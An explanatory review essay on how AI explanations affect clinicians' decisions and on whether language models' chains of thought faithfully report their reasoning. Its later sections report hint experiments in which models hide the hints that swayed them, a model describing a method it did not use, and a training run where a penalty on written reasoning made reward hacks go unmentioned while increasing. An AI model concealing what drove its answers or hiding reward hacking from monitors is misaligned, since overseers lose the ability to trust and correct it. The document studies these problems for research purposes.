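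Some favourable results do not show how explanations affect people's responses to AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people more willing to agree with the AI will make them more accurate, even an empty explanation like those in the diet app.

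A larger review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. It found 53 studies of explanations or of ways to show the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. But the 38 include studies of confidence scores, so they aren't all evidence for explanations. In 22 of the 53, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or overreliance.

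The kind of explanation may account for part of the disagreement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, several of which link better decisions to explanations that show similar cases or name medical concepts. Heat maps and other feature attributions more often improve clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effects on decisions are less clear. Doctors can compare a similar case or a named concept with their patient, which fits Fok and Weld's theory. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and the studies differ too much for a fair comparison between methods.

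These three reviews mostly count and describe studies, so a small experiment can weigh as much as a large one. A meta-analysis combines effect sizes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to that shortfall.

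### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept the AI's advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the designs may do least for those most inclined to accept advice without thinking.

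Deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't remove overreliance. The neurosurgeons always gave their own judgement first but still abandoned eight correct decisions because the AI disagreed. Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite hospitals where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the AI didn't benefit patients. In the one study in their review that compared the two orders, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first.

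Another option is what Bansal and colleagues call adaptive explanations, which change with the AI's confidence. Their system highlighted the evidence for its answer and, when its confidence was low, also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People agreed with the AI less often in these low-confidence cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. After rejecting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one, and the system did not warn them about mistakes it made with high confidence.

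Showing users the AI's confidence in a prediction has a similar risk. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which this improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the displayed confidence was very high.

Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, so that people look at the evidence first, and using software to highlight contradictions. Both ideas still need testing. Reading sources would take users time, and removing explanations to make people read them would reduce accuracy when the model is usually right.

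Many clinicians in Jabbour's trial didn't know about bias, but teaching people about AI may not help. Jackson and colleagues found little evidence on this, and what they found is discouraging. In one study, lessons about AI didn't change clinicians' trust in it. In two others, knowing more about AI either had no effect on performance or was associated with worse performance. A specific warning, such as that a model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in patients over 80, may be more useful than general knowledge.

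Someone has to find the bias before anyone can give that warning. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before hospitals use them. For the model in the trial, comparing its predictions with confirmed diagnoses in each age group would have been enough to find the bias.

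## Whether language models explain themselves truthfully

You can ask a language model whether it is using patients' ages, which nobody could ask the biased model in Jabbour's trial, and it will reply in fluent prose. Afroogh and colleagues call such a reply a self-explanation. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from a model's outputs on altered inputs, but a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer. The explanation may be a good argument for the answer and still leave out what led the model to it.

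An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use the early steps when it writes the later ones, but it doesn't have to. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the chain of thought as text that may come after the real computation, run alongside it, or be only a small part of it.

### What a faithful chain of thought needs

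Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. They set four conditions for a chain like this to be a faithful explanation:

- Each step makes a difference. If someone changes 13 to 14 in the model's reasoning and it still answers 30, that step did nothing.
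- The answer depends on the steps and not on something else. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies it and answers 32 without mentioning where the number came from. The other steps are then just decoration.
- The steps include everything that was critical to the answer.
- The steps are sound, meaning that they follow the rules of good reasoning.

A truthful explanation doesn't require a record of every calculation in the network. Barez and colleagues accept Fleisher's view that an idealised account can be enough for understanding. They also concede that the reasoning doesn't strictly have to be sound, because a model may reason badly and report that accurately. Soundness matters instead to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

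Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on this assumption. Among the medical AI papers, 14 of 35 did so.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't compare a chain of thought with the real computation, so they add a cause of their own and see whether the model reports it:

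1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that suggests a different answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a mild one: "I think the answer is...", followed by "but I'm not sure."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

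The score in *CRoS* (2026), for example, is

(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

Suppose a model gets 100 questions right, and wrong hints then change 40 of its answers. If ten of the 40 chains of thought behind those changed answers acknowledge the hint, the score is 25%. The score leaves out the 60 answers that didn't change, so it doesn't show how easily hints sway the model.

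On a multiple-choice question, a model may choose the suggested answer by chance, in which case it has no influence to report. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions to make this less likely. It is also hard to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes chains of thought that never mention the hint, those that mention it but argue for the answer entirely on the answer's merits, and those that use the hint as a reason. The second kind still gives the impression that the hint made no difference.

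### How often models disclose the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they began the prompt with solved examples and reordered the answer options in these examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, even when they gave detailed reasons for a wrong answer.

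Those models came before reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and information that the model shouldn't have had. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

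*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% when a user had suggested the answer and 35.5% for the kind of hint that models acknowledged least.

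These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints from users, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but a five-point gap might not be. It is also risky to conclude from 25% in 2025 and 89.9% in 2026 that models in general have become more truthful, because the figures come from different models and different judges.

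Young also searched for key words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and include only the arguments for their conclusions. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

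Models may also be much less likely to disclose a helpful hint than a harmful one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* gave models correct hints on questions they had got wrong, and had to discard only three responses for openly deferring to the hint. A user who just wants the right answer has little reason to mind, but a developer who reads these chains of thought would overestimate the model, because it seems to have solved problems whose answers it had been given.

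Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, since a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint may lead a model to consider option C first and find an argument for it that then determines the answer. The chain would omit what prompted the argument but describe the argument correctly. Barez and colleagues mention this objection and reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Hint tests can't distinguish a model that reached its answer through the argument from one that copied the hint and made up the argument afterwards. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the difference.

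### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as the model answered prompts. One prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backward from the hint. The calculation needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

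The best-known example is the sum 36 + 59, which the model worked out along two paths at the same time:

- One path estimated the size of the result from features for adding something near 36 to something near 60.
- The other path worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.

If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

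When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: 6 plus 9 is 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. Its training texts are full of people explaining how to carry the 1, while its own way of adding developed because it produced correct sums, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

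The school method does not describe what the model did, but it does prove that the sum is 95. It is more useful for checking the sum than the accurate two-path account, which supports the answer only if you already trust the estimate.

The experiment shows that a model can be wrong about how it got an answer, but it doesn't show that chains of thought generally have no effect on the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model by current standards, and it gave its explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer.

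### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Trying to solve this problem by training models to write better explanations can go wrong, as an accident at Google shows. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

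Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

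These three figures measure different things, and it helps to combine them. If hacks increased as much as the signs of hacking did, the numbers for every 100 hacks at the start of the run would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By this rough estimate, silent hacks quadrupled, but anyone judging the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half.

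In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This suggests the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model, but the direction makes sense. A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by hacking less or by mentioning it less, and training will favour whichever is easier to learn. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

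The same problem arises if people reward explanations for looking careful. Training then produces careful-looking explanations whether or not they match the model's mechanism, so they become worse evidence about the model as they become more convincing. A similar effect may explain Zhu and colleagues' finding that preference training made a model's errors harder to spot.

However, leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be truthful. According to Young, when Anthropic's researchers trained models only on results, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some kinds of training may help. *CRoS* proposes a reward for reasoning that causes the answer, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. A model can't earn this reward just by writing more persuasively, but it may still learn to satisfy this test and not others.

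### Reasoning that the model can't do without

Hint experiments are in one respect a skewed test of chains of thought, because they select cases where the model least needs the written steps. It can follow a hint without reasoning at all. On harder tasks that require a long calculation, the model generally has to write down intermediate results and use them later, because it can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two analyses from 2025, one by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

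Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by altering them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought and measures how they affect what the model writes next. If changing 13 to 14 in the triangle problem changes the answer from 30 to 31, the model was using that step. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar research, in which the link between reasoning and answer was stronger on problems that needed more computation and in models trained to reason. Larger models without that training often bypassed their chains of thought.

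But a model can need its chain of thought and still leave something important out of it. For example, a programming agent may need to plan a long piece of work in writing, but the plan may not mention that it chose one design over another because of a user's offhand remark. Models also sometimes keep writing well after they have settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls this part of the chain "performative".

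Future models may also need written steps less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of thoughts. The argument from necessity weakens as models become able to calculate more without writing.

For now, a chain of thought is a good source of hypotheses about a model's mechanism. Google DeepMind's researchers used one this way in the Gemini 2.5 Pro shutdown case, and the success of their fix is much stronger evidence for their reading of the chain than the text alone. Monitoring a model for misconduct can work with less faithful text, because misconduct only has to show up in it often enough for a monitor to catch it. Monitoring helps validate the model by showing when and how often it misbehaves, but Google's penalty made the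 chain of thought less useful for this.

### Checking the derivation

A written derivation can also help a reader check a prediction, as the highlighted route does in Fok and Weld's maze example. A reader who knows the Pythagorean theorem can use the derivation to confirm that the triangle's perimeter is 30 cm, even if the model took the number from a hint. For this purpose, the derivation has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be faithful to how the model got its answer.

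This check can even catch answers that came from a misleading hint. A wrong answer to a mathematical problem can't have a correct derivation, so the model's steps must contain a mistake. In the trigonometry example, a reader could have checked the cosine with a calculator.

A mistake in the derivation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found models that made an error in one step and corrected it later without saying so. For example, a model might write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then add the correct length, 13 cm, to the other two sides. A careful reader would reject that derivation even though the perimeter is right. The reader can also tell from the inconsistency, without looking inside the network, that the text leaves out part of the computation.

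Checking works much less well when the answer doesn't follow from a derivation. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model recommends refusing a woman because of her short employment history and high rent. Both facts may be true and reasonable grounds for refusal. But the model could have written an equally sensible paragraph for approving her, based on her savings and her record of paying bills on time. If her parental leave was the deciding factor, checking the stated reasons won't reveal it. Fluent reasons may also make the loan officer more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, as participants were in Kim and colleagues' study.

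The applicant needs a faithful explanation, and the paragraph the model wrote may not be one. The bank can get better evidence by rerunning the model without the parental leave in her file, as it could with any other black box.
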